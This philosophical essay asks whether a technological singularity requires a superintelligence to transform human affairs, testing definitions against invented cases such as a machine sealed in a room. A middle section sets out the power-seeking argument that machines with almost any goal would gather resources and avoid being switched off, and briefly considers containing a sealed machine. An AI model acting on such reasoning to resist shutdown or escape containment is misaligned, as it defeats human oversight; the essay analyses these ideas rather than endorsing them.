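Suppose engineers finish a program that would be superintelligent if it ran, decide it is too dangerous to run, and lock it in a safe on a disk. This is physically possible, since a stored program does nothing until someone runs it. But the engineers would have trouble knowing that the program was superintelligent, because they couldn't test it without running it. They would have to infer its abilities from smaller versions of the same design.

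In Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), human researchers explore an old data archive in the outer reaches of the galaxy and unknowingly wake a superintelligence stored there. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Vinge, Vernor*, it had been asleep for five billion years, and the entry's word "reawakened" implies that it had run before. While asleep, it was harmless to everyone who stayed out of the archive. Once awake, it takes over several civilisations, and the weapon that finally stops it causes trillions of deaths.

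A machine that runs for an hour before its builders shut it down is a different case, because it could go through an entire intelligence explosion in that time. At a million times human speed, the figure Vinge used for a confined mind, it would do about 114 years of human thinking in an hour.

The engineers would then have to destroy its results and keep quiet about it, because the news alone that such a machine had worked would be valuable. Until the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945, governments could doubt that an atomic bomb would ever work. A rival laboratory that heard about the hour would likewise know that its own project was worth funding, so the machine would have affected the world even if none of its work survived.

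### Nothing left to want

A superintelligence could also be running and connected but idle. Its only goal might be to keep a tank of water at 20 degrees, and the tank might already be at that temperature. The machine could design a malaria vaccine, but doing so wouldn't serve its goal.

Whether such a machine is plausible depends partly on what Chalmers describes as a disagreement between David Hume and Immanuel Kant about reason and value. In Hume's view, a system can have any values, including ones that a tank of warm water satisfies, no matter how intelligent and rational it is. In Kant's view, some values are more rational than others, and a fully rational being would also be fully moral. Chalmers suggests that if intelligence brings that kind of rationality with it, an intelligence explosion would also bring a "morality explosion", and the resulting machines would presumably be benign.

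A benign superintelligence could hardly spend its time tending a water tank while children died of malaria, unless it had concluded that interfering in human life was wrong. Its idleness would therefore need a special explanation on Kant's view that rationality leads to morality, but not on Hume's view that intelligence doesn't determine values. Chalmers leans towards Hume's view but isn't certain.

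In *Golem XIV* (1981), by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, the Pentagon develops a series of supercomputers to help it fight wars. The most advanced of them, Golem XIV and Honest Annie, go on developing by themselves and lose interest in the military's purposes. Golem lectures on philosophy to human audiences and pauses its own development for a time so that people can still follow it. Honest Annie says nothing to anyone. A reader's review on Cannonball Read (2021) says she has broken off all contact with the people who built her, while her power seems to have grown far past anything they foresaw.

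Golem eventually falls silent too. The *Golem XIV* page on Lem's official site, Lem.pl, calls this an "inexplicable departure from the human world", although the huge machine stays where it was.

Honest Annie comes closer than Golem to a superintelligence that changes nothing, because Golem has listeners. But the Pentagon still loses a weapon it paid for. Her silence shows only that she isn't talking to people. She could be indifferent to them, or she could equally be doing something to them that they can't detect.

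### Gone

In Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), a lonely man called Theodore falls in love with Samantha, his artificially intelligent operating system. Samantha and other customers' systems outgrow their users, write an upgrade that lets them run without matter, say goodbye and leave together. Theodore's city looks the same afterwards. Theodore and some others have changed, but in the way a love affair changes people, and the systems don't seem to have affected anyone's job or lifespan.

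The futurist John Smart's transcension hypothesis (2012) holds that advanced civilisations generally leave the visible universe. As they find ways to do more computing with less space, time, energy and matter, they move into ever smaller and denser structures, until they live in something like a black hole and have in effect departed. This resembles an extreme version of Hutter's inward explosion. Smart offered it as a reason why we see no aliens, but it works only if nearly every advanced civilisation makes the same choice, because a single one that spread outward could be visible across enormous distances.

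A gentler departure might happen through economics, without anyone deciding on it. Superintelligent machines might come to want things that people have no use for, and might work too fast for trade with people to be worth the wait. They could move to orbit or the asteroids, where energy and raw materials are abundant. People would go on buying food, care and company from one another, and after a few generations it might seem to them that superintelligence had never happened.

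This story depends on the machines not wanting what people need. The machines would start on Earth, and although it contains only about 0.0003 per cent of the solar system's mass, they could reach its metals and energy more easily than anything in the asteroid belt. Refined tastes would not protect people either, since human tastes have become more refined over the centuries and people still dig mines and clear land to satisfy them. If the machines bought up energy and gave back nothing people could use, people would get poorer.

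Before the separation, a maturing superintelligence would also have to work out what it needed, and this period could be violent. Descendants who thought nothing had happened might have forgotten it. A historian could correct them, which would be impossible if the superintelligence had always left human affairs alone.

Chalmers also considers isolation, one of four options he lists for humans in a "post-singularity world", alongside extinction, inferiority and integration. Under isolation, people and superintelligent machines would have little or no contact, perhaps because one group or both lived in virtual worlds. He expects many people to dislike this option, which he compares to a cultural and technological isolationism that is blind to progress elsewhere. He therefore treats the singularity as having happened even if people live apart from the machines.

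Departure has a very different result when the people are the ones who leave. In Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime*, travellers who have spent the intervening time in stasis fields find that an evolving humanity has left Earth behind "like an abandoned playground", in the words of The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction. Human affairs have changed almost as much as they could, although nothing happened to the travellers themselves.

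### Waiting, or out of reach

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) propose in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that ancient civilisations exist but are dormant, waiting for the universe to cool. They call this the aestivation hypothesis, after the summer dormancy of some animals.

The argument starts from a law of physics. Irreversibly changing one bit of information, for example by erasing it, uses up an amount of energy of at least

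E = kT ln 2,

where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At today's cosmic background temperature of about 3 degrees above absolute zero, one joule pays for about 3.5 × 10²² erasures. In some 1.4 trillion years, the background will settle at about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees, and the same joule will pay for about 4 × 10⁵². A computer can avoid erasing bits in most of its calculations, but it still has to do so when it corrects errors. A civilisation that wanted to compute as much as possible would therefore gather energy early and spend it late, for a gain of about 10³⁰.

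Minds that ran as software could pause themselves until the universe was cold, so the wait might seem to take no time. Sandberg and colleagues expect the initial expansion to be brief and the sleeping civilisation to be compact and passive. Their explanation works only if dormancy leaves the universe "largely unchanged", which is one of their six assumptions. The other five are that some civilisations matured long before ours, expanded over large volumes, solved their coordination problems and can hold their territory, and that at least some of them choose to sleep.

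Dormant civilisations might still have set limits on human history. Sandberg and colleagues point out that a civilisation defending its territory would have to stop young civilisations inside it from advancing beyond a certain point, or eventually admit them to its own system. If we live in such a territory, our development may have a limit that we haven't reached yet.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that a civilisation in our universe would gain nothing by waiting. Erasing a bit moves disorder, or entropy, somewhere else. Any system that isn't yet fully disordered can take it, though the aestivation argument assumes that it must go into the cosmic background. For example, an engine running between two objects at different temperatures can power the erasing and push the disorder into the cooler one until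 their temperatures are equal. This doesn't involve the cosmic background, so the background's temperature doesn't affect how many bits the civilisation can erase.

According to Bennett and colleagues, a civilisation gains by waiting only after it has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up every such difference within it. Until then, the cooling of the universe is an extra reason to seize as much matter as possible, including matter that would otherwise be useless. If they are right, a superintelligence that wanted to maximise its computing would be busy and conspicuous. A superintelligence might still sleep for some reason other than waiting for the universe to cool.

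A superintelligence could be too far away to affect us, whatever its motives. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so light that leaves a sufficiently remote galaxy today will never reach Earth. If a superintelligence appeared in such a galaxy tomorrow and rebuilt every star system in it, nobody on Earth would ever be affected. A dormant superintelligence might wake and a confined one might be released, but under known physics this isolation would be permanent.

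### Withheld

The owners of a superintelligence might keep it secret because they fear thieves, regulators or the machine itself. Others might not know what to do with it and use it only for routine work such as checking invoices.

Inventions have gone unused in this way before. By 1973, mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had worked out the principles of public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first meeting to agree on a key. The agency kept this secret until 1997. Researchers in the United States independently found the same principles and published them in 1976 and 1977. Secure commerce on the internet grew out of the published work, and the British discovery had almost no effect.

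A secret superintelligence would be harder to leave alone, because its owners could always ask it for something. If its investment advice made them rich, other investors would be poorer. A government that used it to prepare for every negotiation might change the course of history without anyone else knowing why. Secrecy alone is therefore not enough to keep human affairs as they were. The owners would also have to be extraordinarily restrained, or fail for years to agree on what to ask.

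### The cases and the five criteria

The table shows which criteria each case meets if engineers designed the machine in the top row directly and all the others came from an intelligence explosion. To meet the prediction criterion, a case only has to remove people's grounds for trusting forecasts.

| Case | Existence | Explosion | Transformation | Prediction | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
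| Finished but never switched on | Depends | No | No | For its builders | No |
| Switched off after an hour | Yes | Yes | No | For its builders | To its builders |
| Running in public view with nothing left to want | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Departed after living among people | Yes | Yes | Depends | Yes | Yes |
| Alien, and waiting for a colder universe | Depends | Depends | No, so far | No | Depends |
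| Alien, and in an unreachable galaxy | Depends | Depends | No | No | No |
| Secret and barely used | Yes | Yes | No | For its owners | To its owners |

Whether the disk in the safe meets the existence criterion depends on whether a stored program is a mind. Chalmers assumes that someone with a capacity will exercise it, given enough motivation and reasonably favourable circumstances. Being switched off is more than an unfavourable circumstance like sleep, because a sleeping physicist still has a working brain, while the disk has no parts that could think. Until someone adds a computer, the disk is more like instructions for making a mind than a mind.

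The disk on its own is not a superintelligence, and a high score on Legg and Hutter's formula wouldn't make it one, because the formula gives a score to any rule for turning perceptions into actions, even if nothing follows the rule. In 2000, Hutter published the equation for an ideal agent called AIXI, which gets the highest possible score under the later formula, although no computer could run it. If a description were enough, the singularity would have happened when he published that equation. But a program already installed on a powerful computer, needing only someone to press a button, is a borderline case.

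The machine that ran for an hour is an easier case. It still meets the existence criterion after being shut down, because that criterion requires only that a smarter-than-human intelligence has existed.

The Singularity Institute's definition, "the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence", covers the two alien cases because it doesn't limit where the intelligence is created or who creates it. Taken literally, it means the singularity may have happened before the Earth formed, billions of years before Vinge's forecast of 2005 to 2030. Presumably the definition concerns human technology. Specifying that would exclude both cases because of their origin, without requiring the machine to affect anybody.

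Whether a superintelligence in the unreachable galaxy exists "yet" may have no single answer. In relativity, when two events are so far apart that light can't travel from either to the other, observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which happened first, and neither is wrong.

The departed machines might meet the transformation criterion if they had large enough lasting effects. A departure that took down the electricity grid and half the economy would be an upheaval on Kurzweil's scale, unlike what happens to the lovers in *Her*.

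Sandberg and colleagues predict that sleepers would suppress natural processes that waste resources they want later, and that astronomers could look for signs of this. The sleepers would then be observable, though nobody has noticed them. The secret machine's owners have noticed it, so whether it meets the visibility criterion depends on whether "people" means anybody or the public.

### Whether superintelligence must transform the world

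If every superintelligence transforms its surroundings, most of these cases cannot arise. Chalmers makes a narrower and a broader version of this claim. His forecast of a "transformative impact" applies only to machines that produce apparently superintelligent outputs, so neither the disk in the safe nor Honest Annie is an exception to it. Later he writes, "If there is AI++, it will have an enormous impact on the world." This version covers every superintelligence, so a single silent one would refute it.

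Chalmers is more guarded about whether there will be a superintelligence, which he predicts only "absent defeaters". Some defeaters are motivational, and he considers these the most likely. People may decide not to build the machines or may prevent others from doing so, and a machine more intelligent than us may decline to create a successor because it sees that a successor would be against its interests. Other defeaters are situational, such as a war or an energy shortage.

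His definition covers only what stops intelligent systems from creating further intelligent systems, not what stops them from affecting people. A superintelligence might refuse to build a successor and still cure cancer, or build a hundred successors in a distant galaxy and affect nobody here. But the same division between missing motives and unfavourable circumstances also works for effects on the world. The contented machine lacks a motive, while distance and a missing power supply are unfavourable circumstances. In the case of the secret machine, its owners lack the motive.

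Chalmers's claim about impact would fit every case in the table if he added "absent defeaters" to it, but "defeater" would need a narrow definition. He notes that his conclusion would be nearly trivial if the word covered anything that would prevent a singularity. Likewise, it would be empty to say that a superintelligence transforms the world unless something stops it. The claim about impact is informative only if the exceptions are limited to a short list of motives and circumstances, and those exceptions must also be uncommon for the claim to be worth believing.

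The main reason to think such superintelligences are uncommon is that almost any goal gives a machine a use for more resources. More computers would help a machine prove more theorems or make more people happy, whichever its goal was. It would also have a reason to avoid being switched off, since it could then no longer pursue that goal. Sandberg and colleagues rely on this idea when they assume that "nearly all goals benefit from more resources". Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review an argument they call the Problem of Power-Seeking, which builds on the same idea. Its conclusion is that, under certain assumptions, advanced AI systems are likely to seek power in dangerous ways to pursue their goals.

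The argument is strongest for goals with no upper limit, such as "prove as many theorems as possible". A goal like "keep this tank at 20 degrees" can be met for the moment, but a machine that aims to be as certain as possible that the tank will stay warm can always become slightly more certain, perhaps by adding a spare heater, then a private power station, then guards. If its builders set 99 per cent certainty as enough, it may stop at the heater. The argument therefore gives good grounds for expecting many superintelligences to seek resources, but one with a limited goal and a tolerance for risk might not.

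A departing machine might find all the energy it wanted without using Earth's resources. The Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so a machine that built collectors around the Sun could leave our share alone and give up very little energy. It would need some reason to do so, however, because a machine that wanted as much energy as possible would have a reason to take even that share.

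The number of superintelligences also matters. Chalmers considers the reply that one machine with a strong wish to create more intelligent machines would be enough for a singularity, whatever the rest preferred. He accepts this if that machine comes first, but otherwise more cautious machines might hold it back. The reply also applies to effects on the world, because a hundred idle superintelligences would not cancel the work of one active one. Suppose each new superintelligence has a 90 per cent chance of staying idle, independently of the others. The chance that twenty of them all stay idle is then 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. Copies of one contented design would not be independent, so the chance that they all stay idle would be higher.

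These considerations make it unlikely that a world with many superintelligences would stay as it was. They support Chalmers's claim as a forecast about what superintelligence would eventually do, but the claim is still false of some individual machines.

### Capability and use

His claim also conflates what a machine can do with what happens once people have it. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, distinguishes between advances in AI methods, the products companies build with them, and people's adoption of those products. Each moves at its own pace, and they expect the economic and social effects to take decades because organisations and institutions change slowly. They cite electricity as a precedent. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little until they had rebuilt the factory around electric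 power, which took decades.

Something similar can happen within a single project. Suppose that writing code takes 40 per cent of the time a team spends on a piece of software, and that design, testing and decisions take the other 60. If coding becomes three times as fast and nothing else changes, the project takes

0.6 + 0.4/3 ≈ 0.73

of its former time, so the team can finish about 36 per cent more projects a year. If coding became instantaneous, the gain would still be only 67 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they show how an enormous improvement in one step can be a modest improvement in the whole.

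Delays in adopting electric motors or existing AI systems can't show that a superintelligence would spread slowly, because a motor is not a superintelligence and there is no agreement that any existing AI system is one. A machine that far surpassed people at every kind of thinking could take over the design, testing and decisions as well, or start its own companies instead of waiting for existing ones to reorganise. It would still have to wait for clinical trials, building permits and voters, unless it found ways around them.

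Electric motors eventually transformed factories, and existing AI systems have already changed the working days of people who write software with them. These examples show a delay between a capability and its consequences, whereas the test case requires that there be no consequences at all. If a superintelligence took forty years to spread through the economy, as electric power did in factories, the singularity would still occur under the transformation criterion, but at a later date.

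## Arguments for and against requiring an effect

Writers on the singularity have mostly chosen a definition without defending it. Anyone asking whether a singularity must change the world therefore has to piece together many of the arguments from passing remarks and test them on invented cases.

### Cause and effect

Vinge called the creation of superhuman intelligence the cause of the coming change. An argument against requiring an effect combines his remark with a principle usually credited to David Hume, that a cause and its effect are separate events:

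1. The singularity is the event that causes the upheaval in human affairs.
2. A cause and its effect are separate events.
3. If two events are separate, the cause can happen without the effect.
4. Therefore, a singularity can happen without an upheaval.

The claims about causes in general are hard to dispute, since a person can strike a match that fails to light. It is less clear that Vinge thought of the singularity as the cause. Later in the same talk, he expects the singularity to come faster than any earlier technical revolution, and says that the "precipitating event" may surprise even the researchers involved. If another event precipitates the singularity, it sounds more like the revolution than like the revolution's cause.

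Even if the singularity is the cause, the conclusion doesn't follow, because some words apply to an event only if it has a particular effect. In *The Individuation of Events*, the philosopher Donald Davidson (1970) discusses Brutus's stabbing of Caesar. The stabbing and the killing were the same event under two descriptions, but a stabbing counts as a killing only if it causes a death.

The argument's conclusion can therefore mean two things. It may mean that the very event we call the singularity could have happened without an upheaval. That is true, just as Brutus could have made the same thrust with his knife and left Caesar alive. Or it may mean that an event could be a singularity without an upheaval. If "singularity" works like "killing", that is false, just as there cannot be a killing without a death. The facts about causes are the same whether "singularity" works like "killing" or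 like "stabbing", so the argument persuades only someone who already thinks it works like "stabbing".

Davidson also describes events that we identify by how they end. For example, a stone's roll to the bottom of a hill isn't over until the stone gets there. Kurzweil defines the singularity as a period of transformation, so the upheaval is part of the event, just as reaching the bottom is part of the stone's roll. By that definition, the premise that the singularity causes the upheaval is false.

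This objection doesn't depend on Davidson's theory of events. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Events* contrasts him with Jaegwon Kim, who thinks an event is roughly something's having a property. Kim counts the stabbing and the killing as two events, and he could say the same of the creation of a superintelligence and the singularity. But the killing would still require a death, and the singularity might still require an upheaval.

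In his essay, Davidson proposed that events are identical if and only if they have exactly the same causes and effects, though he later retracted this. The proposal doesn't show that an event with no upheaval among its effects can't be the singularity. It compares events that actually happen, and doesn't determine what an event could or couldn't have caused if history had gone differently.

### The charge of triviality

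A second argument against requiring an effect concerns what people can sensibly doubt:

1. Someone who understands the word "singularity" can doubt that a singularity would transform the world.
2. If transformation were part of the word's meaning, nobody who understood the word could doubt this.
3. Therefore, transformation is not part of its meaning.

This is a reconstruction, which extends to "singularity" the worry that Chalmers has about defining "defeater" too broadly.

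People who use "singularity" as Chalmers does can doubt whether it would change anything. A reader of Kurzweil who had the same doubt would seem to have missed his definition. The argument therefore shows what Chalmers means by the word, but not that everyone else means the same.

Including transformation in the definition of the singularity leaves the interesting questions open. Every murder has a victim by definition, but we can't infer from that that a murder will happen. Likewise, if a singularity must transform the world by definition, it is still a bold claim that one will happen. People can also still ask whether a superintelligence would transform the world, because the definition of "superintelligence" hasn't changed.

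Every definition makes some statement trivially true. If the singularity is defined as the creation of a superhuman mind, then it is trivially true that the singularity will produce such a mind, even though many skeptics doubt that one will be produced.

A more practical danger is that someone will change definitions halfway through an argument. Suppose a company shows that its new machine surpasses every human expert. A commentator calls this the singularity, adds that the singularity by definition transforms human life, and concludes that human life is about to change. Either definition would be safe if used throughout, but the commentator applies the word under a definition that requires only superhuman intelligence and then draws the conclusion from one that requires a transformation.

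### The origin and purpose of the word

The case for requiring an effect often begins with history. In numbered form, the argument is:

1. People introduced the word "singularity" for a break in human history.
2. A word keeps its original meaning unless its users change it.
3. The users of "singularity" have not changed it.
4. Therefore, a singularity requires a break in human history.

The claim about the word's introduction has support in the literature. Eden treats the remark that Ulam attributed to von Neumann as the canonical definition. Chalmers instead credits Vinge with introducing the term in 1983, and says in a footnote that von Neumann had used it in a related way. Who introduced it matters little here, because Vinge also had an upheaval in mind, which he compared to the rise of human life on Earth.

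The weak premise is that the meaning of "singularity" hasn't changed. Chalmers, for example, uses the word for an intelligence explosion, whether or not it affects people. Other words have moved further from their origins. "Atom" comes from a Greek word for something that can't be cut, but physicists still call the things they split atoms.

However, the older meaning of "singularity" is still used alongside the newer one, while the older meaning of "atom" has mostly disappeared. People who require a break in history are using an established sense of the word, and they can reasonably keep using it, but the word's history doesn't show that Chalmers is misusing it.

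Another argument appeals to the word's purpose:

1. A good definition of "singularity" should pick out what people care about when they use the word.
2. They care about what would happen to human life.
3. A superintelligence that changed nothing would leave human life as it was.
4. Therefore, a good definition excludes it.

No single author sets out these steps, but the Foresight Institute essay uses similar reasoning to set aside local improvements that don't affect the world economy.

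A government trying to prevent a disaster would want to know about the sealed machine on the day it started running. If the word "singularity" required an effect, it wouldn't apply until the disaster had begun, which would be too late to help prevent it.

People's concern for human life gives them a reason to have words for both the upheaval and the machine that might cause it, but that concern doesn't determine which of the two should be called the "singularity". Doctors similarly have one term for latent tuberculosis, in which a person carries the bacteria but has no symptoms and can't infect anyone else, and another for the disease, in which the person is ill. They need the first term to decide whom to treat early and the second to decide who needs care now.

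### The singularity in a black hole

Physicists also use the word "singularity", and they apply it to something nobody outside could ever see. An argument from physics against requiring an effect might run:

1. The singularity in a black hole lies behind a horizon, and nothing that happens there affects anything outside.
2. It is a singularity all the same.
3. The technological singularity takes its name from the one in a black hole.
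4. Therefore, a technological singularity can also happen without affecting anything outside.

The argument is a construction, but Eden supplies the comparison. He thinks the term comes from black holes rather than from mathematics. At the centre of a black hole, in theory, quantities such as density become infinite, or lose their meaning. Around the centre is the event horizon, a boundary from which not even light can escape. Its radius is

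r = 2GM/c²,

where G is the gravitational constant, M is the mass of the hole and c is the speed of light. For a hole as massive as the Sun, the radius is about 3 kilometres.

Black holes hold stars in orbit and heat the gas that falls towards them, but these effects depend on the hole's mass and rotation. They would be the same whether the centre held a true singularity or an extremely dense lump. If a black hole of the same mass replaced the Sun, the Earth would freeze but stay in its orbit. Likewise, the sealed room's electricity bill does not depend on what the computer is thinking.

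The premise about hidden singularities therefore holds, but extending the conclusion to technology raises a problem. A singularity in physics is a breakdown in space and time, even when a horizon hides it. Ulam's singularity is a breakdown in human history, and if people outside the sealed room live as they always have, there is no such breakdown for the room to hide.

Eden also describes a different breakdown, which could happen inside the room. He writes that intelligence tests would become meaningless for minds orders of magnitude more intelligent than ours. If the singularity is the point where our measures of intelligence fail, the sealed machine has reached it. The comparison with physics then holds, but only because this definition does not require an effect on people.

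The black hole metaphor also doesn't fit neatly. Eden compares the emergence of superintelligence to both the event horizon and the singularity at the centre, but in physics a traveller crosses the horizon before reaching the singularity, and someone who stays outside never reaches it. Vinge's readers were supposed to be heading into the black hole, whereas the people outside the sealed room are more like astronomers orbiting one at a safe distance.

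Physics provides evidence against the visibility criterion. Many physicists suspect that "naked" singularities, which have no horizon around them, can't exist. They couldn't suspect this if a singularity had to be visible by definition.

### A fifty-year delay

Suppose engineers build a superintelligence in 2040 and seal it in a room at once. In 2090 their successors open the door, and within a few years human life has changed beyond recognition. Opponents of requiring an effect could turn this invented case into an argument:

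1. If a singularity requires an upheaval, this one happened in either 2040 or 2090.
2. It didn't happen in 2090, because nobody built a superintelligence that year.
3. It didn't happen in 2040, because what happened in 2040 can't depend on a decision in 2090.
4. Therefore, a singularity doesn't require an upheaval.

People who identify the singularity with the upheaval will see nothing wrong with dating it to 2090. Gregor Mendel published his experiments on inheritance in peas in 1866, but biologists largely ignored them until 1900. Historians correctly date Mendel's discovery to 1866 and the rise of genetics as a science to the years after 1900.

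The date is harder to settle for someone who thinks the singularity is the event that causes the upheaval, and that it counts as a singularity only because it causes one. Philosophers have argued about the same problem with killing. In Davidson's example, a man poisons a spaceship's water tank while the ship is on Earth, and a traveller drinks from it on reaching Mars and dies. Davidson identifies the killing with the pouring of the poison, so he accepts that the man has killed the traveller long before the traveller dies. People wouldn't normally call the pouring a killing until the traveller died, but it could already be one. By this reasoning, the singularity happened in 2040, though nobody could have known it at the time.

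Jonathan Bennett's *Shooting, Killing, and Dying* (1973) describes a duel in which one man shoots another at dawn and the victim dies at dusk. Bennett says there was a single action, a shooting at dawn that became a killing at dusk. An action can acquire a new characteristic after it is over, just as a man can become notorious after his death. Richard Wagner's mother gave birth to the composer of *Parsifal* in 1813, but that description of her act wasn't true until he composed the opera, about 1880. Similarly, if the victim of a shooting dies after the gunman's arrest, prosecutors can change the charge from assault to homicide, although the gunman has done nothing more.

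Bennett's account undermines the premise that what happened in 2040 can't depend on a decision in 2090. The decision makes a new description true of the day the engineers built the machine, without changing the machine retroactively.

*When Did the Killing Occur?* rejects Davidson's early date, the view that a killing happens only when the victim dies, and a suggestion that killings have no location in time. It argues that people can locate a killing in time, but less precisely than a shooting. A similar answer for the sealed machine would be that the singularity took place sometime between 2040 and the 2090s.

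| View of the singularity | Has it happened by 2060? | Date given in 2100 | If the door never opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is the creation of a superhuman mind | Yes | 2040 | It happened in 2040 |
| It is the upheaval | No | 2090 or soon after | It never happens |
| It is the cause of the upheaval, dated as Davidson dates a killing | Yes, but nobody can know | 2040 | It never happens |
| It is the cause of the upheaval, dated as Bennett dates a killing | The event has happened but is not yet a singularity | 2040 | It never happens |
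| It is the cause of the upheaval, dated as in *When Did the Killing Occur?* | No clear answer | Between 2040 and the 2090s | It never happens |

The length of the delay is another problem for the 2040 date. Davidson observes that the longer an effect takes, the less justified we are in calling the original action alone the cause. Suppose a chemist locks a bottle of poison in a cabinet, and fifty years later a stranger pours it into someone's tea. Most people would say that the stranger did the killing. In the case of the sealed machine, someone also had to decide to open the door, so the cause of the upheaval might be the opening of the door, which would put the singularity in 2090.

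### Descriptions that wait for the future

The philosopher Arthur Danto thought that historians constantly describe events in terms of what came later. *What did Danto show?* explains his thought experiment of an Ideal Chronicler, who knows and records everything as it happens but doesn't know the future. In 1618, the Chronicler could record that some men in Prague had thrown others out of a window, but not that the Thirty Years' War had begun, because nobody could know it would last thirty years.

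Danto called the missing sentences "narrative sentences". Haddock explains in *Danto's Dialectic* that such a sentence refers to at least two events at different times but describes only the earlier one, and is true only if the later one takes place.

Danto's Chronicler provides a useful test for definitions of the singularity, although Danto wasn't writing about machines. If engineers build a mind far more intelligent than any human in 2040, and it causes an upheaval in 2090, the Chronicler can record the mind's creation in 2040. By the existence criterion, the Chronicler can also write then that the singularity has happened. If the singularity is defined as the cause of an upheaval, the Chronicler can't write that until 2090.

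A term can be legitimate even if we can tell only in hindsight whether it applies. *What did Danto show?* quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett on the origin of species. When a small group of animals becomes separated from the rest, nobody can tell whether a new species is beginning, because that depends on what happens to their descendants over many generations. Biologists can identify the split as a speciation event only afterwards, but they still use the term. So even if we might need similar hindsight to identify a singularity, that is not a good reason to reject the requirement of an effect.

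*What did Danto show?* also separates two reasons why a perfectly informed observer might miss an event's importance. The future may still be open, as it was in Prague, or the observer may not yet have the right concept. Astronomers took photographs that included black holes before anyone had the concept of one. If the engineers of 2040 had no concept of superintelligence, they might record everything their machine did and still not realise what it was. The existence criterion would be met that year, because their lack of the concept wouldn't make the machine any less intelligent.

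### Three precedents

Several beginnings that are now famous led to nothing for a long time, or were known to almost nobody at the time. They are useful comparisons for the sealed machine, although they seem at first to support opposite conclusions.

In the first century AD, about 1,700 years before steam engines transformed industry, Hero of Alexandria described a hollow metal ball that spun as steam escaped from two bent pipes. Nobody says that the Industrial Revolution took place in Roman Egypt, which seems to favour requiring an effect. But Hero's device failed to transform industry partly because it was too weak and wasteful to do much work, whereas the sealed machine could have a large effect if it were given the opportunity.

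The Norse landing in North America about a thousand years ago seems to count against requiring an effect. Archaeologists have found the remains of Norse buildings at L'Anse aux Meadows in Newfoundland, along with wood cut with metal tools in 1021. The settlers soon left, and their visit had little lasting effect on either side of the Atlantic. Even so, it would be a strange mistake for a historian to deny that they landed because nothing came of it.

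An event can be momentous even if it is secret. On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi and his colleagues started the first controlled, self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction under the stands of a sports ground in Chicago. It produced only about half a watt, and the public didn't learn of it until after the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945. Historians nevertheless date the first chain reaction to 1942.

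People also call the day of the first nuclear chain reaction, in 1942, the beginning of the atomic age. If the project had ended the next morning and nobody had ever repeated the experiment, that day would still have seen the first chain reaction, but it wouldn't have begun an age. Calling it the beginning of the atomic age also depends on the weapons and power stations that came later.

The other precedents follow the same pattern. Hero built a steam device but didn't start an industrial revolution, and the Norse landed on a continent but didn't colonise it. In each case, people have one word for the event and another for the change it led to, or might have led to. "Singularity" has been used for both, so the precedents can't show whether the sealed machine is one.

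### The power to transform the world

A compromise would be to say that a singularity requires the power to transform human affairs, whether or not anything uses it. This middle view is a construction, although Thorstad's remark about human fate coming to depend on artificial agents is close to it. The argument for it is:

1. The singularity matters because something far more intelligent than people gains power over their future.
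2. It has that power before it uses it.
3. Therefore, the singularity happens when the power exists.

This view has some attractive results. A confined superintelligence whose keepers could release it at any moment would count as a singularity, because human history would already depend on their decision. A superintelligence in an unreachable galaxy wouldn't count. The view has to specify that the power to change history comes from superhuman intelligence, or the nuclear arsenals of the Cold War would have been a singularity too.

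It is hard to say whether a machine has a power that something always prevents it from using. A glass wrapped in thick foam is still fragile, although it won't break if dropped. Philosophers say that the foam masks the glass's fragility. Other obstacles remove an ability at the moment it would be used. Suppose a guard watches the sealed machine and will instantly cut its electricity if it tries to get a message out. The machine would be fully capable until it tried, and would then lose all its abilities.

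The glass stays fragile because its fragility depends only on how it is made. A machine's power to transform society, unlike its intelligence, also depends on its surroundings, so sealing the room might remove that power.

Defenders of the middle view could say that a machine has the power to transform the world if there are any circumstances, however remote, in which it would do so. Then even a machine at the bottom of a sealed mine would have this power, because someone might have left the mine open. Nearly every superintelligence would qualify, and the middle view would hardly differ from the existence criterion. They could instead count only what the machine can do in its actual circumstances. A machine that could never get out would then have no power over human affairs and would not qualify unless its circumstances changed.

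A more promising version asks how easily the circumstances could change. If there is a 2 per cent chance each year that someone will open the door, the chance that it will open within fifty years is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64,

or 64 per cent. If the yearly chance is one in a million, the fifty-year chance is only about 0.005 per cent. Human history depends on the machine to a serious degree in the first case and hardly at all in the second. There is no obvious number at which the singularity would begin, but people manage to use words such as "dangerous" without one.

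This version has an odd consequence. If nobody can open the door until someone invents a new cutting tool in 2070, the singularity would happen in 2070, although nothing changed inside the room that year. But a woman can become a widow when her spouse dies on the other side of the world, without any change in her own body. Likewise, if the singularity is a relationship between a machine and human society, a change in society can bring it about.

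The middle view is therefore coherent, but it describes something different from both a superhuman mind and an upheaval. It is closest to what someone responsible for safety would want to track.

### Doing without the word

Some disagreements disappear when people stop using a particular word. The philosopher William James described a man who walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves to keep the tree between them. James's companions argued about whether the man goes round the squirrel. James pointed out that they had nothing left to argue about once they distinguished two meanings of "going round". The man does go round the squirrel if the phrase means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means passing in front of it, to its right, behind it and to its left.

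Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, turns this idea into a test called the method of elimination. The people who disagree must stop using the disputed word and try to state their disagreement in other terms. If they can find a real disagreement that was part of the original dispute, the dispute was about more than the word; otherwise, it was probably verbal. For example, people who disagree about whether someone is a murderer may find they also disagree about whether he used a knife on the victim, while people who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet may find they agree on everything else about Pluto.

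If Ana says the sealed machine is a singularity and Ben says it isn't, they can try describing the case without using the word "singularity". They then agree that the room contains a mind far more intelligent than any human and that human life is going on as before. Chalmers also suggests giving each meaning its own label. If singularity₁ is the creation of a superhuman mind and singularity₂ is a break in human affairs, Ana and Ben agree that singularity₁ has happened and singularity₂ hasn't.

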